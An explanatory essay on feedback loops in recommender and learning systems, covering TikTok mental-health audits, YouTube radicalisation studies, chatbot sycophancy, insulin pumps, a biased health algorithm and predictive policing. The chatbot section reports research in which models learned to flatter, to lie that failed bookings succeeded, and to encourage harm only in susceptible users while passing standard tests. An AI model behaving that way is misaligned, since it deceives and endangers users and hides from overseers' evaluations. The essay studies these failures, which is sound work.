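In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) applied the same kind of test to mental health. On the first day, half of their 30 new accounts searched for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely" and the other half for phrases such as "depression help". Each account then went through 40 videos a day for a week, while a language model classified each video by whether it concerned mental health.

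| How the account behaved | Share of videos on mental health |
|---|---|
| Watched these videos for 25 seconds longer than others | About 45% |
| Watched every video for 6 to 8 seconds | 16–20% |
| Left these videos after about 7 seconds and watched others for longer | 11–13% |

The wording of the search hardly affected these totals, but it did affect the mix of potentially supportive and potentially harmful videos. Among accounts that watched mental-health videos for longer, those that had searched for help got more supportive videos than harmful ones, while those that had expressed distress got more harmful videos than supportive ones. Some harmful videos appeared in every condition, including some about suicide and self-harm.

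Jamie and colleagues conclude that a single search has a lasting effect on the feed even if the user then avoids the subject. This may be right, but all 30 accounts made a search, so the study can't show what the feed would have contained without one. Its definition of mental-health content also included coping strategies and general well-being, and TikTok may show some of that to anyone. The accounts that avoided the subject still watched about 7 seconds of each unwanted video, because the software needed that time to classify it. A person who swipes away at once might remove more of this content from the feed.

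### Whether feeds escalate

The evidence for escalation is weaker. In the mental-health audit, avoiding the subject reduced the number of videos about it, but a similar proportion of the remaining videos were potentially harmful. Harmful videos became more common during the week for accounts that expressed distress and kept watching, but concentration alone could explain this. The labels are also rough, since the language model scored only 65 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure when researchers compared its judgements of harmful content with a person's.

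Campaign groups report more dramatic results. *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (named in the article as the Center for Countering Digital Harm). Six accounts posed as 13-year-old boys and paused on or liked videos about appearance and muscle building. Self-harm videos appeared within five minutes, and harmful "looksmaxxing" videos, which promote improving one's looks, sometimes by extreme means, appeared within eight. The group says that the feeds escalated quickly, but five minutes gives a feed hardly any time to escalate, so the self-harm result mainly shows that a new account can reach such content very easily.

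Amnesty International ran three teenage test accounts in France that showed an interest in mental health. Within three to four hours, the accounts received videos that romanticised suicide, according to *TikTok still steering vulnerable children and young people*. Two of the researchers behind the cloned accounts helped with the automated tests for the full report, *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), so the two projects are not entirely independent.

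Academic audits have produced conflicting findings about the general pattern. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) notes concerns that feeds steer people towards more extreme material, but also cites studies in which feeds kept to the user's existing stance or moved quickly to popular, mainstream videos.

A more basic limit of all these tests is that automated accounts have no emotional response to what they watch. They can't get bored, close the app or ring a friend, and distress can't make them watch for longer than their rules allow. They also usually have only one interest, while most people have dozens. An audit can therefore show what TikTok recommends to an account that behaves in a certain way, but not how many people behave that way or how the videos affect them.

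### Histories donated by real users

European law gives people the right to a copy of their data, and researchers can ask them to donate it. The Washington Post collected six months of viewing data from more than 1,000 TikTok users, covering nearly 15 million videos. YPulse's *Once TikTok's algorithm learns users' vibe* (2025) reports that the users' average daily watch time roughly doubled over the period. Such data show what people did but not what they would have done with another feed.

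Donations also come from a self-selected group. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) invited 1,590 survey participants to donate their TikTok data. Only 430 signed up, and 203 of those didn't follow through, probably because of privacy worries. People who are ashamed of what they watch may be the least likely to donate their data.

TikTok's files list each video and the time at which it started, so researchers have to estimate viewing time from the gap before the next one. A long gap might mean interest, distress or an unattended phone, and the platform faces the same ambiguity. In *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), researchers could recover the details of only about 70 per cent of the videos in each history. If the missing ones include videos that TikTok has since removed, donated data will understate exposure to the worst material.

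### Extreme videos on YouTube

On YouTube, researchers have tried to separate the recommender system's influence from what viewers already wanted. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, set out three signs that would point to recommendations as the cause:

- People would watch more radical content on YouTube than they read on other websites.
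- They would mostly arrive at it from another YouTube video.
- It would become more frequent towards the end of a session, especially a long one.

Studies of real viewing have not found this pattern. On average, people's consumption of radical videos did not increase over time or during a session, and it closely matched what they consumed elsewhere. This suggests that prior interests explain much of this consumption.

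Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, surveyed 1,181 Americans and used a browser extension to record both the YouTube videos they watched and the recommendations shown beside them, typically for 133 days in the second half of 2020. They used expert lists to identify "extremist" channels, such as those of white supremacists, and "alternative" channels, which try to make discredited views respectable.

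Nearly all the viewing of these channels came from a small group of people who had scored high on racial resentment or hostility to women. They often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. Only 3 per cent of people who did not already subscribe to such a channel watched one of its videos after YouTube recommended it.

Chen and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound. YouTube had changed its system in 2019 to recommend less borderline content, and susceptible people may have become radical before then. A browser extension also doesn't record what people watch in YouTube's phone app.

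*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), also by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, combines real viewing histories with automated accounts to estimate what the same person would have watched under different conditions. Neither real histories nor simple automated accounts can show this alone. Some bots replay a real person's viewing, and others follow only the recommendations according to a fixed rule. The difference between them is an estimate of how much the person's own choices add. On average, bots that relied entirely on the recommendations ended up with videos that were less partisan than those the real users watched, and the gap was widest for people who watched a lot of partisan content.

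These results count against the theory that YouTube's recommendations were pulling ordinary viewers towards political extremes, but they don't transfer easily to sad videos on TikTok. Subscriptions explain much of the extreme viewing on YouTube, whereas in the Washington Post's TikTok data, about 90 per cent of the videos that most users saw came from creators they didn't follow. Prior interest is also less reassuring when the videos are about self-harm. If a feed mostly shows them to people who are already thinking about self-harm, it is reaching the people most at risk.

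### Whether the videos make people worse

The Commission's spokesperson listed stress, sadness, anxiety, low self-esteem, body dissatisfaction and worsening eating disorders as possible effects. Several kinds of evidence make this plausible. Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier research linking harmful fitness and dieting content to worse body image. Young people and bereaved parents in France told Amnesty International that TikTok had worsened depression and self-harm. In the experiment on X described earlier, people who saw more hostile political posts immediately felt sadder and angrier. However, a change of mood during a session is much easier to show than months of worsening illness, and testimonies can't show what would have happened without the videos.

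The main difficulty is reverse causation, in which distress leads people to the videos. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 teenagers are depressed, and that sad videos have no effect on anyone. Half of the depressed teenagers linger on such videos enough to fill their feeds with them, compared with a tenth of the others:

| | Depressed | Not depressed | Share depressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed full of sad videos | 100 | 80 | 56% |
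| Ordinary feed | 100 | 720 | 12% |

A survey would find depression more than four times as common among people with sad feeds, even though the videos had no effect. Following people over time helps only partly, because someone becoming depressed may start watching such videos before a questionnaire detects the change. Jamie and colleagues cite research showing that warning signs of a suicidal crisis can appear on social media weeks before an attempt.

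Distress may lead Sam to sad videos, and the videos may then prolong the distress, so reverse causation does not rule out harm from the feed. Measuring the videos' effect on distress would take a randomised test, such as one that limits repeated themes for some users and tracks everyone's mental health.

According to Martin, Bloomberg reported on an internal review which found that TikTok had kept about 10 per cent of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after watching a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His case can't establish what caused his death, but TikTok could learn a good deal about average effects from a control group of that size if it also measured users' well-being.

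### American senators and a settlement in Alabama

In August 2026, US senators demanded answers from TikTok about Nasca's death. In a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office, senators recalled an October 2021 hearing where they confronted the company with reports of children drawn into rabbit holes about extreme dieting and eating disorders. The letter is relevant to the dispute over what TikTok knew, but it does not show how often such rabbit holes occur.

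TikTok also recently reached a settlement in Alabama. European officials said that it "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their own case. An order about notifications or endless scrolling might shorten a session without changing which videos the user sees next, so it would leave the loop in Sam's example largely intact.

### People who look for sad videos

Some people seek out videos about depression or breakups because they help, perhaps by offering practical advice or the experience of somebody who has been through the same thing. The mental-health audit found potentially supportive videos in the same feeds as harmful ones, so a platform that removed all videos on these subjects would take away both. A limit on repetition could also cut someone off from a useful series about recovery that they had just found.

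People may watch a video to the end whether it comforts or distresses them. Asking people what they want, as the Commission proposes, would help those who are watching against their own wishes. It would do less for someone with an eating disorder who sincerely asks for more weight-loss videos, because the videos could still do harm even if the system interpreted the request correctly.

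## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Chatbots already learn from users' ratings, the kind of explicit feedback that the European Commission wants TikTok to use more. But a rating doesn't show why the user gave it. Somebody who asks about a business plan may press thumbs-up because the advice was good or because the answer called the plan brilliant. If the user was responding to the praise but the rating is treated in training as a sign of useful advice, the signal is mis-attributed, and the next model will tend to praise more plans. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

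### From ratings to a reward

The second model that developers train to predict people's ratings, known as the reward model, gives each answer a score, r. The difference between two scores should match how often people prefer one answer to the other. The usual formula is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If people choose answer A over answer B in 60 per cent of comparisons, A's score is higher than B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, whether they chose A for its accuracy or its flattery.

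Training then makes high-scoring answers more common, while a penalty keeps the chatbot from changing too much. If only two answers are possible, the ideal result is:

new odds of A = old odds of A × e^(β(r_A − r_B))

Here β is the strength of the training. Suppose A flatters the user, B corrects a mistake, and the chatbot starts by flattering 20 per cent of the time:

| Raters who prefer the flattering answer | Flattery after weak training (β = 1) | Flattery after strong training (β = 5) |
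|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27% | 65% |
| 45% | 17% | 8% |

If a modest majority of raters prefer flattery to correction, training on their ratings can produce a chatbot that flatters most of the time. The same training makes flattery rarer if most raters prefer correction.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and test how often each case occurs. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average. Generating more candidate replies and keeping the highest-scoring one increased sycophancy on these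 questions and reduced it on the others.

Shapira and colleagues also suspect that training is more likely to reward agreement when the person who asked the question rates the answer. Someone who holds a misconception may prefer a reply that repeats it, whereas an independent rater may know better. The researchers haven't tested this, but if they are right, it is a reason to be especially careful with thumbs-up data, which come from the people who asked.

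### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and likely to please the user. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each of these changes had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

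A useful approval signal can make training favour flattery if it is given enough weight. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 30 per cent of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.71 to 0.69. If it counts for 40 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though both signals are as accurate as before.

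Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. A/B tests like this measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and usage. If users had been giving flattering answers a thumbs-up, a test based largely on their approval was likely to count the extra flattery as an improvement.

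Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because of positive signals from users, a decision it now calls wrong. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

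OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, and it hasn't published a test that removes only the thumbs signal. That signal may have been one of several causes. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The company also promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when an A/B test looks good.

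### How ChatGPT picked up goblins

A reward can also reinforce the wrong feature of an answer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such case to a reward the company designed to encourage a particular style.

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent, mostly in metaphors. The increase didn't look alarming until GPT-5.4, when OpenAI employees and users noticed many more mentions of creatures. The words were especially common among users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional personality that told the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in other responses.

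OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets examined. It therefore encouraged the model to repeat the words themselves, not just to be playful, which the words may well signal.

The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions. During training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without them, although the reward applied only with them. OpenAI describes a feedback loop:

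1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the high-scoring answers contain a creature word.
3. Training makes the word more common in the model's answers.
4. OpenAI uses some of those answers as examples for the model to imitate in a later stage of training.
5. The model becomes even more likely to use the word.

A small preference can grow quickly in such a loop. In an invented example, 1 per cent of answers contain a goblin metaphor, and each of these is twice as likely as any other answer to become a training example. If each new model uses the metaphor exactly as often as its training examples do, the share rises to 2 per cent after one round, 7 per cent after three and 24 per cent after five. An odd metaphor can therefore be worth investigating even when it appears in only one answer in a hundred.

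OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and its training examples contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 used these words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though the Nerdy personality was never an option in it. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress them.

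The mentions of goblins did little harm and were unusually easy to trace because a computer can count a word. The search still took months and several models. It also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs proved legitimate. Excessive agreement would be much harder to find by counting words, because an agreeable answer needs no particular word and is often correct.

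### Manipulating only the users who reward it

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that learned to behave badly only towards the people who would approve. This is harder to notice than flattery directed at everyone, because other users don't see it.

The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. Williams and colleagues retrained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, let it talk to more simulated users, and repeated the process. There were four kinds of conversation:

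- *Therapy.* Users wanted support for harmful behaviour, such as drug use or violence, and the model learned to encourage it.
- *Booking.* A booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it, and the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded.
- *Advice.* Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- *Politics.* The model learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

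These behaviours appeared within a few rounds when all the simulated users gave exploitable feedback. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2 per cent of users reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. Descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2 per cent and give everyone else appropriate advice.

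The large majority didn't prevent this because a model that can tell the groups apart can treat them differently. In a simplified version with 1,000 users, giving everyone good advice pleases 980 of them, and giving everyone harmful encouragement pleases the other 20. A model that gives each group the response it prefers can please all 1,000. It can do this without changing anyone's preferences, by finding the people who already reward the wrong answer. The result held even when the descriptions didn't say outright that these users were gullible.

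Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. Adding examples of safe behaviour had little effect, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the model went from lying about failed bookings to a subtler fault, discouraging people from booking at all.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Adding safety examples improved some scores without reducing the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations.

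The researchers set the rules for which simulated users would reward harm, and they acknowledge that the simulated feedback doesn't represent real users in every setting. Their model also learned mainly from these users' approval, while a company like OpenAI combines user approval with other signals. The experiment therefore can't establish how often deployed chatbots target susceptible people, but it does show that a test on average users could miss the problem completely.

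### How people judge agreeable answers

Real people tend to rate agreement highly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases on average.

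Three experiments with 2,405 people then measured the effects. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people talked to an approving or disapproving chatbot about a real conflict of their own.

| Effect of approval, compared with disapproval | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
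| Belief that one was in the right | +43% to +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or repair the relationship | −21% to −28% | −10% |

Participants rated the approving answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were more willing to use the same chatbot again. Telling them that an answer came from a person instead of an AI did not significantly change how far it swayed their judgement of the conflict.

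The experiments had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from critical replies making people more apologetic. That would be a good result in the imagined conflicts, but in the real ones some participants may have been in the right.

People also often choose a sycophantic chatbot when they can compare it with others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A platform that recorded only their choice would not have captured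 this difference between feeling understood and getting useful advice.

Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), describes an October 2026 experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart that found a similar conflict between liking and learning. They asked 438 people to discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default settings. People liked the validating chatbot more, but felt they learned more from the challenging one and wrote longer replies to it. The default model had much the same effects as the validating one.

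Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called sycophantic models "objective" or "fair". Yet in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people asked to rate chatbots for sycophancy gave much higher scores to those designed to be sycophantic. People may recognise flattery when a question draws attention to it but miss it when they are absorbed in their own problem.

A chatbot can also favour a user's view without flattering them or saying anything false. In an experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people decided how many paid tasks to do. The chatbot was 28.7 percentage points more likely to mention a reason for doing more, such as the good hourly pay, when the person leaned towards doing more than when they leaned towards doing fewer. Each reason could be sound, so a rater who checked only for errors could find nothing wrong.

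*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some users credited ChatGPT's validation with real benefits for their mental health, while others no longer knew which of its answers to believe. A user's approval of a supportive answer isn't mis-attributed if they needed support.

### What memory adds

Many chatbots store notes about a user and add them to later conversations. OpenAI said in 2025 that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. Later studies have found large increases in some models and none in others.

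Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 American students, with an average of 90 queries each. They then asked five models about ten conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Sometimes a model also received a student's earlier conversations, or a memory profile summarising them. The table shows how often the models failed to suggest that the person had done anything wrong:

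| Model | No context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise the answer, which came with the profile, may matter more than the information about the user. Llama also became 15 points more agreeable after unrelated, computer-generated conversations, so some of its increase may not come from knowing the user.

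Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, point to a second cause, which is what the notes leave out. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief, then asked a related question. Three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, supplied notes on the conversation. For GPT-5.2, the table shows how often an answer that was correct without any context changed to the one the user's mistake implied:

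| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The sycophancy rate of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 rose from 1.6 per cent with the full conversation to 40.2 per cent with Mem0. The notes tend to keep the user's claim and drop the chatbot's correction. On moral questions, the rate with Mem0 was similar whether the chatbot had challenged the user's mistake (42.1 per cent) or supported it (43.7 per cent). When the user then admitted the error, the rate fell to 6.9 per cent. In further tests, both the content of the notes and the way the prompt presented them increased sycophancy.

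A passing remark becomes a lasting fact about the user, much as a thermostat might store a guest's temperature setting. Notes can also preserve something true. When the user had been right and the model initially wrong, notes led it to the correct answer on 72 to 87 per cent of the moral questions. Bensal and colleagues reduced sycophancy without making the system worse at recalling facts, either by including the chatbot's side of the conversation in memory or by storing a summary of the whole exchange.

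Besides mistaken beliefs, *PersistBench* (2026) identifies notes about a person's identity, which can prompt flattery, and claims of expertise, which can lead a model to defer to a user who is plainly wrong. Both the conversations in Bensal and colleagues' study and the memories in *PersistBench* contain deliberately strong cues, so ordinary memories may have weaker effects.

### What ratings still catch

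Ratings are hard to give up because they record more than flattery. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, the reward models gave the correction the higher score on most questions.

Users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, seem to penalise harm they have already recognised. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify more than 500,000 rated interactions. The share of thumbs-up ratings was above average for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user left a moral judgement or personal decision to Claude. It was also above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they didn't know the beliefs were false. It was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or sent a message it wrote, and the conversation contained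 signs of harm such as regret.

Anthropic's reward model did better than users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest. On 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over people's judgement, choosing the answers the model scored highest neither increased nor reduced this behaviour much.

Later models also flatter less on some measures. In the system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main model, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69 per cent for free users and 75 per cent for paying ones. GPT-5.1 was also steady in Jain and colleagues' memory test, although it still sided with the wrongdoer 41 per cent of the time. Hall and Hart's results suggest that a popular model's default behaviour in 2026 was still close to validating users.

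Users can push a company back towards agreeableness. After people complained that GPT-5 was too formal, OpenAI made it warmer, adding phrases such as "Good question". *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company as saying its internal tests found no rise in sycophancy. The developer who started the thread was already complaining that "Great question!" had begun to appear in answers.

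## Everyday and high-stakes personalisation compared

A chatbot that overuses "Great question!" is a nuisance. In high-stakes personalisation, a learning system makes decisions about individuals, and one error can harm somebody's health or take away their liberty or livelihood. A system that picks the wrong playlist and one that picks the wrong dose of medicine have often misread their data in the same way. However serious they are, mistakes also differ in the evidence they produce. Some soon produce evidence that they are wrong, while others produce evidence that seems to support them, or none at all.

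### Insulin pumps that adjust themselves

People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, because their bodies make little or none. Too little insulin leaves their glucose high, which damages the body over time, while too much can make them unconscious within hours. An automated insulin delivery system combines a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump, and software that sets the dose. Most systems predict glucose 30 to 60 minutes ahead, according to *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*, and nearly all still rely on the user to enter the amount of carbohydrate in each meal.

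These systems resemble a learning thermostat, because they keep a measured quantity near a target and may also learn from earlier days. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* describes how one model, the Omnipod 5, adapts at two speeds:

- *Every five minutes*, the software predicts the user's glucose an hour ahead. It then raises, lowers or pauses the background flow of insulin to steer glucose towards a target between 6.1 and 8.3 mmol/L.
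- *About every three days*, when the user replaces the Pod (a small pump worn on the skin), the software calculates a new baseline for that flow from the insulin the user has been getting.

Sources disagree about how much past data the second calculation uses. A German and Austrian guideline, *Automated insulin delivery (AID) systems, physical activity and sports*, says that the last 12 to 15 days matter most, while *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise* describes a six-day memory that gives older data less weight. Either way, the baseline depends partly on doses the software set, so a feedback loop is possible.

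If a sleeping child lies on the sensor, the pressure can make it read too low. The software attributes the reading to low blood glucose and stops the insulin, and the child's real glucose then rises. Altnickel (2026), in *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle*, followed a ten-year-old boy on a different system, CamAPS FX, for 14 days and saw this sequence repeatedly. His carers intervened on 12 of the 14 nights, for one to two hours at a time, and gave 18 extra doses of insulin by hand over the two weeks. Each extra dose risked pushing his glucose too low, because automatic delivery resumed once the sensor recovered and added more insulin.

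A case report on one child over two weeks can't show how common the problem is, and this one doesn't count how many interventions followed false readings. The boy's glucose was steadier overall with the system. Trials in adults with type 2 diabetes also favour such devices. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) combined ten randomised trials with 786 participants and found that automated delivery increased time in the normal glucose range by more than five hours a day.

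A falsely low glucose reading probably has little effect on what a system like the Omnipod learns. Suppose somebody uses 40 units of insulin a day, half of it as a steady background flow, and a false reading stops that flow for an hour. The day's total falls by 0.83 units, or 2 per cent. An equally weighted 12-day average falls by less than 0.2 per cent, and any extra insulin given for the rebound offsets part of that. The main danger is the missing insulin that night, whereas a thermostat that stores a guest's preference can stay wrong for weeks.

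Users also enter false data on purpose. *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle* quotes a woman who enters "fake carbs" to make an open-source system deliver more insulin. She gets the dose she wants, but the system records food she hasn't eaten.

Several rules limit the size of a mistake:

- The Omnipod 5 can deliver background insulin at no more than four times the learned baseline.
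- If it loses the sensor's readings for more than 20 minutes, it can fall back on the learned baseline or the rate in the user's settings, whichever is lower, as *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes* explains.
- Some older pumps that stop insulin after a low reading restart it within two hours, according to *Severe Hypoglycemia*.

These rules don't need to identify why a reading was wrong, but they don't remove all the danger. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* warns that a sensor that reads too high can cause an overdose. Four times the baseline is a lot of insulin if the error lasts. A false low is easier to detect because it leads to a real high, which the sensor can measure once the child rolls over.

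### Spending mistaken for need

American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses, and many use commercial software to choose them. By industry estimates, this kind of software scores about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

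Patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score qualified for the programme automatically, and the software referred anyone above the 55th to their doctor for consideration. Black patients tended to be sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

The software didn't use race, and it accurately predicted the next year's medical costs, as it was trained to do. In the top 5 per cent of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But the hospital wrongly treated cost as a measure of need. Among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty can make care hard to reach even for people with insurance, and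 that distrust and discrimination may also play a part.

Cost was therefore a poor target, and treating low spending as a sign of good health was mis-attribution. Designing a thermostat to treat an untouched dial as a sign that the user is satisfied is a similar mistake.

If equally sick patients had received equal scores, Black patients would have made up 46.5 per cent of those who qualified automatically, instead of 17.7. The researchers also trained three new versions on the hospital's data, each to predict something different. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores:

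| What the version predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first version to the last. But the first two columns differ by only a few points, so someone comparing only general accuracy might consider the versions interchangeable.

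Human judgement corrected very little of this. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who joined the programme, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random. This difference could be due to chance.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. Training the software to predict a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues then began working with the company, unpaid, on a version it could release.

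This error did not require a feedback loop. Researchers could find it because the hospital kept health records for all patients, including those it hadn't selected.

### Patrols that find crime where they look

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied PredPol, which police in Los Angeles and other American cities were using. PredPol borrows a model of earthquake aftershocks:

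predicted rate = background rate + sum over past incidents of θω × e^(−ω × time since the incident)

Here θ is how much one incident raises the expected number of later ones, and ω is how quickly that effect fades. The incidents include crimes that residents report and crimes that officers discover on patrol. Officers can discover crimes only where they go, so more patrols produce more records. If the software uses those records to measure crime, it mis-attributes the effect of patrolling to crime.

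Ensign and colleagues recount a 2016 simulation in which Lum and Isaac ran PredPol on police records from Oakland, California. To estimate where drug crime really occurred, Lum and Isaac used public-health data to create an artificial population of likely drug users. The software kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from the estimated crime rates.

Ensign and colleagues explain this with the same kind of urn as in Maria's feed. They add a ball for an area whenever officers find a crime there. They prove that if officers find a crime on 10 per cent of visits to area A and 11 per cent of visits to area B, the share of patrols going to B eventually approaches 100 per cent.

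With such a small difference, B would take a very long time to get most of the patrols. B's records grow roughly in proportion to A's raised to the power 1.1. If each area starts with 100 recorded crimes and the software keeps every record, police would have to record trillions of crimes before B got 90 per cent of the patrols. In a real city, the initial records would affect where patrols go far more than the extra percentage point would.

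Patrols concentrate much faster if crime rates differ more or if the software discards old records, which gives each new record more weight. Ensign and colleagues combined both conditions in a simulation of two areas of Oakland, where the estimated crime rates would justify sending 56.7 per cent of patrols to the first. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model moved towards sending every patrol to that area.

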